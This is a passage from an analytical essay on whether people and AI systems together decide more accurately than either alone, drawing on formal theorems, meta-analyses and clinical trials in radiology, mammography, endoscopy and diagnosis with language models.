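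Theorem 4 covers teams that sometimes depart from a view the person and machine share. For such a team to be more accurate than either, each correction margin must exceed Pr(110) − Pr(001), the accuracy lost by abandoning correct shared views minus the accuracy gained by abandoning wrong ones. This condition comes from rearranging the two subtractions above. It holds for any set of yes-or-no cases, whatever the people were thinking, so it can be used to find where a team gained or lost accuracy, but not why.

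### Radiologists and endoscopists

Campagner and colleagues apply the test to data from seven medical studies. In each study, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then made a final diagnosis. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, and in another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips. The table shows how many judgements had each pattern.

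| Pattern | Doctor alone | Machine | Final diagnosis | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
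| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

In the MRI study, the radiologists made the machine's diagnoses less accurate overall when they overrode them. When they disagreed with the machine and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the machine had agreed, since 11 of those answers were correct and only one was wrong. The final diagnoses therefore included 46 fewer correct answers than the machine's. They were 77% accurate, compared with 80% for the machine alone and 76% for the radiologists alone.

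In the colorectal study, the endoscopists were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they kept their own answer. When they switched to the machine's answer, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times. Both conditions hold, and the endoscopists and the machine together scored 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the machine alone.

The counts also show how well the doctors could tell whether they or the machine had made the mistake. When the radiologists disagreed with the machine, they kept their answer 91% of the time when they were right, but also 84% of the time when they were wrong. The endoscopists kept theirs 64% of the time when they were right and only 23% of the time when they were wrong.

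Someone who can't tell these situations apart at all will never produce complementarity by choosing between the two answers. Suppose the radiologists had kept their own answer in exactly half of all disagreements, whoever was right. They were right in 223 disagreements and the machine in 284, so they would have kept about 112 right answers and 142 wrong ones, making the team less accurate than the machine alone. The same would happen if they kept any other fixed share of their answers, because whichever of the two is more accurate overall is always right in more of the disagreements.

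Common measures of how people use advice can therefore be misleading. When they were right and the machine was wrong, the endoscopists switched to the machine's answer 36% of the time, compared with 9% for the radiologists. The endoscopists look more prone to automation bias, but they gained more from the machine because they also accepted most of its good corrections. In a third study, of ulcerative colitis, doctors who had made a mistake rejected the machine's correct answer 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The doctors and machine together still scored 84%, compared with 83% for the doctors alone and 80% for the machine alone.

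Conversely, a doctor can accept most good advice, reject most bad advice and still be less accurate than the machine alone. Suppose the machine is right in 50 of the 75 cases where they disagree. The doctor follows it in 30 of those 50 and overrides it in 15 of the 25 where it is wrong. She has then corrected 15 of the machine's errors but introduced 20 of her own.

### What seven studies can show

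Doctors and the machine together were more accurate than the doctors alone in all seven studies, but more accurate than the machine alone in only three.

| Study | Machine | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% |
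| Endoscopy, small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The machine was more accurate than the doctors in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine makes people intervene less, so they miss its errors. Their data don't fit that explanation well. In each of the four failures, the doctors kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements (87% for the radiologists), and they would have scored higher by deferring to the machine more often.

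A simpler explanation is that a more accurate machine is harder for a person to improve on. In the MRI study, the machine was right in 284 of its disagreements with the radiologists, and the radiologists were right in 223. To match the accuracy of the machine alone, they needed to keep their correct answers at about 1.27 times the rate at which they kept their wrong ones, but their actual ratio was 1.08. The required ratio will usually rise as the machine improves, so a reviewer who once raised accuracy can start to lower it without changing how she works.

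The X-ray result is the largest gain but has the weakest basis, with only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. It is also the one that needed Theorem 4. Where the orthopaedists had agreed with the machine, they abandoned 16 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, a net loss of six. However, their human correction margin was 36 (45 against 9) and their algorithmic correction margin was 33 (38 against 5), so the team still gave 30 more correct answers than the machine and 27 more than the unaided doctors. The 10 corrected errors are odd because the machine had agreed with the doctor each time. A second look at the image may have helped, and if so, some of the team's gain over the unaided doctors isn't due to the machine's answers.

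Five of the seven studies used a simulated machine. Simulation lets researchers control how often the machine is wrong, but the simulated mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of real software. Both studies of real systems found complementarity, but two studies are too few to show that real systems do better. The doctors also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so the results may not apply to an official who sees a fraud score first.

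Some of the totals also don't match the numbers of doctors and cases. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans each would produce 1,440 judgements, not 1,548, and seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each would produce 84, not 288. Some doctors may have judged the same case more than once, but the paper doesn't explain the differences. It describes the analysis as an illustration, not a controlled validation of the theory.

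A benefits agency would struggle to apply the test to live cases, because it never learns the truth about many of the claims it pays. It could use old files with known outcomes, and ask officials to record one answer before they saw the machine's output and another afterwards.

### No safe rule for combining two estimates

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining an official's probability estimate with a model's can be less accurate than either alone. Such rules include averaging the two probabilities or following whichever estimate is more confident. An agency that adopts one to avoid relying on officials' judgement therefore risks making less accurate decisions.

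The theorem assumes that the official and the model are both well calibrated. A rule takes their two probabilities and returns "fraud" or "honest". It is called reliable if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two in every possible set of cases. This is a low standard, since complementarity requires the rule to be more accurate than both. Yet the theorem shows that a rule can meet it only by always following the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

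An example built by their method shows how averaging fails. Suppose an agency has 120 claims of three kinds:

- 30 honest claims
- 70 fraudulent claims that the official can't distinguish from the honest ones, but the model can
- 20 fraudulent claims that the model can't distinguish from the honest ones, but the official can

The official and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 120 claims, 100 look alike to the official. Since 70 of these are fraudulent, she gives each of the 100 a 70% probability of fraud, and she is certain about the other 20. The model can't distinguish between 50 of the claims, 20 of which are fraudulent, so it gives each of the 50 a 40% probability. It gives each of the other 70 a probability of either 0% or 100%.

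For the 30 honest claims, the average of 70% and 40% is 55%, so the rule labels them all as fraud. It gets the other 90 of the 120 claims right. The official alone also gets 90 right, because she labels every claim as fraud, while the model alone gets 100 right. If we add another 120 claims with the roles reversed, the official gets 100 of those right and the model 90. Across all 240 claims, the official and the model each get 190 right alone, but averaging their estimates gets only 180 right.

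The general proof works the same way. For a rule that sometimes departs from the official and sometimes from the model, Peng and colleagues construct one set of cases in which departing from the official is a mistake and another in which departing from the model is a mistake, then combine the two sets.

Calibration doesn't prevent this because it describes each party's estimates separately. In the example, 70% of the claims that the official rates at 70% are fraudulent, but none of the claims that she rates at 70% and the model rates at 40% are. Even an estimate of 95% can be badly wrong when the other party disagrees. Only complete certainty is safe, because nothing the other party knows can change it. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could decide and the other could override only obvious errors. The official who has found a forged payslip would be correcting such an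 error, as would the doctor who knows about the broken leg.

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that an agency can't know in advance that averaging will work, not that averaging usually fails. It also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. If the agency wanted probabilities and scored them by squared error, the average would never do worse than the less accurate party.

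An agency can do better if it has records of the official's estimate, the model's estimate and the outcome for each claim. In the example, the agency would find that every claim rated 70% by one and 40% by the other was honest. A rule based on this pattern would classify all 240 claims correctly. Software can also learn from such records when to pass a case to a person.

Independent errors can help as well. If three people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. But with only one official and one model, there is no majority when they disagree. Their errors may also be correlated, especially if the model learned from cases that officials had labelled.

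Even when errors are independent, the right rule for combining the two judgements depends on the mix of cases. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the official and the model each classify 80% of both honest and fraudulent claims correctly. Each alone gets 800 right. If the agency investigates only claims that both of them flag, it catches 64 of the frauds and clears 864 honest claims, so it gets 928 right. But if a specialist unit receives 1,000 claims of which 900 are fraudulent, the same rule gets only 672 right, while the official or the model alone still gets 800.

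The agency may not want the more accurate method, either. In the first group of claims, requiring both flags reduces wrongful investigations from 180 to 36 but increases missed frauds from 20 to 36. The agency should prefer the official alone if it thinks a missed fraud is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful investigation.

### Where each is better

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask how the errors of the person and the machine must differ for complementarity to be possible. They divide cases into types and give each party a fixed average error on each type. They assume that the team's error on a type is a weighted average of the person's and the machine's, so it always lies between the two.

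Complementarity is then impossible in three situations, and the team can at best match its better member. The first is when neither party's error varies from type to type. The second is when one party is at least as good as the other on every type. The third is when the person gives her own view the same weight for every type, as the radiologists nearly did.

Their medical example shows what a doctor and an algorithm need to be more accurate together than either is alone. Doctors grading a disease from 0 to 5 are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5. Half of the patients are type A and half are type B. In the scenario with complementarity, the errors are as follows.

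| | Doctor | Algorithm | Weight on doctor | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The team does better than the algorithm because the doctor relies on it for type A and on herself for type B. If she uses the same weights but the errors are closer together (1.0 for her and 0.35 for the algorithm on type A, 0.5 and 0.65 on type B), the team's average error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If the errors stay the same but she relies mainly on whichever is less accurate, giving herself 90% of the weight for type A and 10% for type B, the team's average error is 0.79, which is worse than either alone.

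The general condition follows from a short calculation. Let H and A be the average errors of the doctor and the algorithm, and let w be the doctor's weight, which can vary by type. Let d be how much the algorithm's error for a type exceeds its own average, minus the same figure for the doctor. Where the algorithm is the better party on average, the team beats it when

(H − A) × (average of w) < covariance of w and d.

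The left side is how much the team loses by giving weight to the less accurate party. The covariance on the right measures how much the doctor's weight rises for the types in which she has the advantage. In the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the team's lead over the algorithm. When the errors are closer together, the covariance falls to 0.10, which is too low for the team to beat the algorithm.

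Combining the doctor and the algorithm can help even when both find the same cases difficult. In another example from Donahue and colleagues, both do worse on type A, perhaps because the images are blurred, and the team still has an average error of 0.45. It is enough that type A increases the doctor's error much more than the algorithm's.

Complementarity can make predictions less accurate for some people. In the table, the team's error for type B patients is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a team that achieves complementarity always does worse than the unaided person on at least one type of case. If the team did better on every type, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, which would make complementarity impossible. The types needn't correspond to groups such as men and women, but if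 they do, an agency may be reducing its overall error rate by making more mistakes about one group. In the same example, the gap between the two types falls from 0.8 for the doctor alone to 0.02 for the team, so a regulator who compared only the team's error rates would see hardly any disparity.

In the colorectal data, too, the team corrected 1,072 of the unaided endoscopists' wrong diagnoses but got 713 wrong that the endoscopists had got right. The assumptions don't fit those data exactly, because the team also corrected 245 errors that the doctor and the machine had both made.

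### Why facts about the particular case help

The impossibility results apply when the person choosing between two answers has too little to go on, for example when she sees only two probabilities or gives her own view a constant weight. Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on anything about the situation, including facts that neither original answer reflected. The no-free-lunch theorem covers rules that use both parties' probabilities for each case, although Campagner and colleagues describe it as a result about rules that use only each party's overall accuracy. It doesn't cover an official who knows why the two probabilities differ.

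Suppose the model gives a claim a 40% probability of fraud and an official gives it 70%. If she knows only these two numbers, the theorem applies. If she also knows that her estimate comes from a landlord's letter contradicting the claimant's address, and that the model's inputs never include letters, she has a reason to trust her own estimate. In another case, she may notice that her suspicion comes from an employment history the model has already used, and defer to the model. The weight she gives each estimate then varies with which is more likely to be right, as Donahue and colleagues' condition requires.

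Knowing about the letter makes complementarity possible but doesn't guarantee it. The counsellors in 1943 had interviews and personality tests and still did no better than an equation with two variables. Human correction depends on whether the official's extra facts predict the model's errors. Campagner and colleagues connect this with metacognitive sensitivity, or how well a person's confidence tracks whether she is right. An official who is as confident when she is wrong as when she is right will override the model in the wrong cases, even if her file contains more information than the model's data.

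### A score or evidence of reliability

Researchers usually score complementarity by comparing the errors of the person, the machine and the team on a set of cases. The score is 1 if the team made the least error and 0 if it didn't. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that this score can't serve as the standard for a good team.

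One reason is that the test can be applied only afterwards. A doctor looking at a new lesion doesn't know the right answer, so she can't use the score to decide whether to follow her own judgement or the machine's. The test is also purely relative, so a team that is right 55% of the time passes if the doctor scores 52% and the machine 53%. It doesn't measure fairness, the size of the gain or the resources used to achieve it. In the colorectal study, the team made 359 more correct diagnoses than the endoscopists alone. If consulting the machine added one minute to each of the 10,580 judgements, each additional correct diagnosis would have taken about 29 minutes of doctors' time.

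Ferrario and colleagues also think there is no good theory of how complementarity arises. The two conditions in Theorem 1 partly fill this gap by identifying which disagreements produced the gain, but they don't explain why the endoscopists resolved those disagreements so much better than the radiologists did.

Ferrario and colleagues propose to treat past complementarity as evidence that a doctor and a machine are reliable together. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient can't check a diagnosis herself, but she may be justified in accepting it if the doctor and the machine have been reliable together. Other evidence includes whether the team's performance holds up after software updates, whether the doctors are competent to use the system and whether anyone oversees it. Because the evidence can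 come from many sources, reliability is a matter of degree.

This suits the patient's position better than a 1 or a 0, but complementarity is weaker evidence of reliability than the proposal implies. A team that scores 98.9% is very reliable even if the machine alone scores 99%, and the 55% team is unreliable even though it beats both its members. The patient mainly needs to know the team's accuracy on cases like hers, whereas complementarity shows whether she would have been better off with the doctor or the machine alone.

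She may still learn something from it that accuracy doesn't show. Human correction is direct evidence that doctors catch the machine's errors more often than they introduce their own. If an update made the machine worse at recognising one kind of lesion, doctors with that record would be more likely to notice than doctors who had always deferred to it. This is a reason to expect some reliability to survive a software change, although the doctors' past record would not show whether they could recognise a new kind of error.

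A broader standard is also easier to satisfy with documents alone. A sympathetic assessor might have counted Uber's written protocols as a sign of good oversight, for example. A count of the errors that reviewers corrected and introduced would be much harder to fake. Ferrario and colleagues would keep such counts, and they recommend a minimum checklist for reporting results, along with measures that compare the gain in accuracy with its cost. An agency that followed their advice would have to collect new evidence whenever it changed its model, its staff or the way it presented outputs, because its old figures would come from a different process.

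## What medical trials and pooled studies show

Seven clinical datasets are too few to show how often a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments tested more than one condition.

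### Augmentation without complementarity

The meta-analysis expresses each difference in standard deviations, which measure how much results vary between participants. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, which is augmentation. But they scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone, so on average there was no complementarity. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, people with AI would have been 6.4 points more accurate than people alone, but 2.3 points less accurate than the better of the person or the AI alone.

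The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the team beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the team fell short of it by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When classifying bird pictures, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

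A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. That would explain the results for the bird and hotel-review tasks, but they didn't test it in the meta-analysis.

The type of task mattered too. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a judge does with bail or an official with a benefit claim, the team scored 0.27 below its better member. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the team scored 0.19 above. Only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, and the true average for these could be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

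*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence doesn't support reading this as a sign that people and AI were learning to work together. In October 2026, the same three researchers published a second meta-analysis, limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers, nearly all absent from the first. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

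The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that collaboration is getting worse, because the tasks were different and the margins of error overlap. Leaving out unusual experiments also brings the second figure to −0.20. Researchers still rarely test whether the person is needed. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (9%) included the AI alone. The other 91% can show that a doctor or a programmer does better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

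AI agents carried out most of the second analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from another company checked another 30. Its decisions on whether to include a paper differed from the original ones in about five of the 30 cases, which the researchers attribute to its not having the full text. It found no wrong numbers. Because these checks are small for a database of nearly 2,000 results, the averages are more trustworthy than any finding about a small subgroup. One such finding is that teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The researchers tested many features like this without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as exploratory.

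### Whether participants could learn

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical participant attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice and never found out which answers were right, so they could not learn when the AI tended to be wrong.

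Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants received the right answers as feedback. In those conditions, the human-AI team scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two working alone, compared with 0.17 below in conditions without feedback. Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its output, where it was associated with a gain of 0.30 rather than a loss of 0.31. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 comparisons combined it with explanations, so other features of those experiments could be responsible.

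If Berger and colleagues are right, the laboratory average understates how well people do when they get feedback. It may be about right for many officials, because an official who refuses an honest claim will often never learn that it was honest. Explanations would then help her little, or even do harm, unless the agency also tested her on old files with known outcomes.

Some other limits are harder to fix. The averages don't distinguish gains in speed from gains in accuracy, or fatal mistakes from trivial ones. The first analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. Almost 98% of the variation in complementarity it found was not due to sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to how well a particular agency's officials would do with a particular model.

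### Mammography

Doctors have tested AI on a much larger scale in mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer). Many programmes have two radiologists read each woman's images, so an AI system has to improve on a pair of people. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in one Danish region, the first radiologist detected 63.7% of cancers, while two radiologists with a procedure for settling disagreements detected 73.9%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

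The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that screening found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 of every 1,000 in the standard group. Radiologists also did 44% less reading for the AI group.

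More detections are useful only if they prevent cancers from appearing later. The final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference, 82 cases against 93, could easily be chance (p = 0.41), though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents it as 12% fewer interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did, though the results are still consistent with it being 18% worse.

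Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other, according to The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. The groups were almost the same size, so about the same number of women in each should have had cancer. Yet the AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. The 65 extra cancers may be partly due to chance. Some were probably cancers that would otherwise have come to light more than two years later, and finding those early is useful. Others may never have caused any harm. Sánchez notes that MASAI measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

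MASAI is strong evidence of augmentation, since radiologists with AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it, and with less work. It can't show complementarity because the AI never read mammograms alone. Gommers told reporters that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. That is true, but without an AI-only group the trial couldn't have supported replacement or ruled it out. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were mostly experienced.

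Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was larger but not randomised. Two radiologists read each woman's images. At least one used AI support for 260,739 women, and neither did for 201,079. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. After adjustment for this, they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They recalled women for further tests at about the same rate (37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without).

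Before the adjustment, the recall rate was clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. The researchers ran several checks that supported the main result, but some of the team worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. MASAI, by contrast, found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for this early form.

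The "safety net" in PRAIM's software shows how the AI helped. A radiologist first read the images unaided. If she saw nothing suspicious but the software did, it showed her the area and prompted her to look again. This happened in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted the suggestion in 1,077, recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers. They rejected about half of the alerts, so they were not simply following the software's suggestions. The study doesn't report how many of the rejected alerts were right.

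One mammography trial comes close to showing complementarity, which requires comparing the combination with the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, which applied different methods of reading to the same women. For every 100 cancers that two radiologists found, the review reports 104 for one radiologist with AI and 98 for AI alone. The combination therefore detected about 6% more cancers than the AI alone, although the margins of error overlap. Accuracy also depends on the number of false alarms. If either reader can flag a mammogram, a pair will tend to find more cancers than one reader, but also cause more false alarms.

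The same review covers AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which radiologists working individually found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. This is another example of augmentation. The review calculates an average across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. The same objection could apply to an average that combines results from hotel reviews and bird pictures.

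### Doctors using language models

Diagnosis from a patient's history is more open-ended than reading a mammogram, and the best-known trial of AI assistance there had a much less encouraging result. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of complex cases. Half could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use the language model GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

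The trial therefore didn't establish augmentation, and the doctors with GPT-4 were far from complementarity. The model alone outscored them by 16 points, but having access to it hardly helped them. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

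Sánchez proposes a different explanation. In mammography, a radiologist can quickly check the software's suggestion by looking at the area it has marked. Checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, so a doctor can't easily tell when the model is right. This fits both sets of results, though he presents it as a hypothesis. It would also apply to a benefits official, who can quickly check an alert that two addresses don't match but has to read the whole file to check a recommendation to refuse benefits.

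The 92% is also a score for cases that somebody had already written up. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which facts seem unimportant enough to leave out. The trial gave the model and the doctors the results of that work. GPT-4 reasoned better than the doctors from a good summary, but this doesn't show that it would have diagnosed 92% of the patients in a clinic.

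GPT-4 is now an old model, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Sánchez, who last updated his search in August 2026, calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. But he selected the studies by himself and left out preprints. The sources AutoAnalysis used to find experiments include a 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, so Sánchez's review covers only part of the evidence.

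### Trials that planted wrong advice

Sánchez also describes a randomised trial that tested whether doctors notice a language model's mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half received the model's normal suggestions, and half received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though the doctors could choose whether to consult the model. The training didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also can't show whether the model augmented the doctors, because all of them had access to it.

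Dratsch and colleagues had found a larger effect in mammography. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No system in clinical use makes nearly as many mistakes, and no patient depended on the answers, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how many errors to expect.

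A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In another experiment, ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This loss affects only the cancers the AI misses, so if it misses 10% of all cancers, sensitivity falls by 3.2 percentage points overall. To make up for that, the AI has to raise sensitivity for the other 90% by 3.6 points. MASAI suggests that a good system can do this, because the AI group detected more cancers in total, whether or not radiologists relied on the AI too much.

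The machine may not be the cause of these failures, although they look like automation bias. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If that holds more widely, reminding reviewers that software makes mistakes won't solve the problem, and a second human opinion could mislead them just as much.

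### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

The trials so far compare doctors with and without AI at one point in time. A doctor who uses AI every day might also become worse at working without it. The main evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

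Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which software that marks possible adenomas on the screen during a colonoscopy raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. These results show augmentation, since doctors did better with the software than without it. Complementarity in the usual sense hardly applies, because the software can't perform a colonoscopy alone. The 2024 meta-analysis left out tasks of this kind.

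In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how Polish doctors performed without the software after getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a statistically significant fall of six percentage points.

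But this was an observational study, and something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. Detection rates could have been falling anyway, or could vary with the season. The patients may also have been different. Once a centre has the software, its doctors might use it on the patients they worry about most, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the rest. If doctors found adenomas in 50% of high-risk patients and 19% of the others, and high-risk patients went from 30% to 11% of the examinations done without AI, the detection rate would fall from about 28% to 22% with no loss of skill. That is a big shift in the mix of patients, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, so I doubt that it explains everything, though only a randomised trial could rule it out.

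The software could benefit patients overall even if doctors lose skill. If it raises detection by 9 to 14 points when doctors use it and lowers it by 6 points when they don't, patients as a whole benefit as long as doctors use it in more than about 40% of examinations. This assumes that the Polish loss and the gains in the trials would occur together in the same hospital, which nobody has shown. Patients examined during a software failure would still be worse off.

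The finding matters more for laws that rely on human review. If using the machine gradually makes reviewers worse at noticing its errors, an agency that tested its officials in their first month would overestimate how many errors they catch in their third year. Sánchez calls the Polish result an early signal and found no other direct evidence of this kind of deskilling, so it isn't clear whether it happens in other medical specialties, let alone in a benefits office.

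### What a better machine does to the human contribution

Both meta-analyses found that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. In the first, people in these cases scored 0.74 standard deviations higher with AI than without it. But in these cases the team also did worse than the AI alone. A stronger AI therefore tends to increase augmentation but make complementarity harder to achieve.

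As in the seven clinical datasets, a reviewer improves on the machine only if her overrides are right more often than wrong. Let e be the machine's error rate on a yes-or-no question, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The condition is then

c × e > f × (1 − e).

Suppose she performs impressively, correcting half of the machine's errors and overriding only 2% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases as the machine improves.

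| Machine's error rate | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 16 | 84 fewer errors |
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 32 fewer errors |
| 5% | 25 | 19 | 6 fewer errors |
| 2% | 10 | 20 | 10 more errors |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | 15 more errors |

When the machine's error rate is below about 3.8%, the reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects, but she may still be worth having. At an error rate of 2%, she introduces about two errors for each one she corrects, so her review does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are more than twice as bad as those she introduces. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about bail and radiology, where a person might be valuable for preventing a few very serious mistakes.

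In PRAIM, the software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, so 94 healthy women came back for more tests for each cancer the software had missed. At the measured average of 39 seconds per examination, reading them all once takes about 84 hours per cancer found, and Germany requires two readings. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower.

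The radiologists might have found more cancers if they hadn't seen the software's "normal" tag. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. The difference could reflect automation bias, since radiologists read examinations with the tag faster than others. But the numbers are small, and the two groups of women may have differed because the radiologists chose when to use the viewer. Even at the higher rate, fewer than one in 4,000 of these examinations led to a cancer diagnosis.

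The table assumes that a better machine leaves the reviewer's behaviour unchanged, which is unlikely. She may relax and correct fewer errors, or learn to override correct outputs less often. None of the trials above tested the same doctors with both a weaker and a stronger model, so they can't show which effect is larger. If she ends up always agreeing with the machine, her review has no effect on accuracy.

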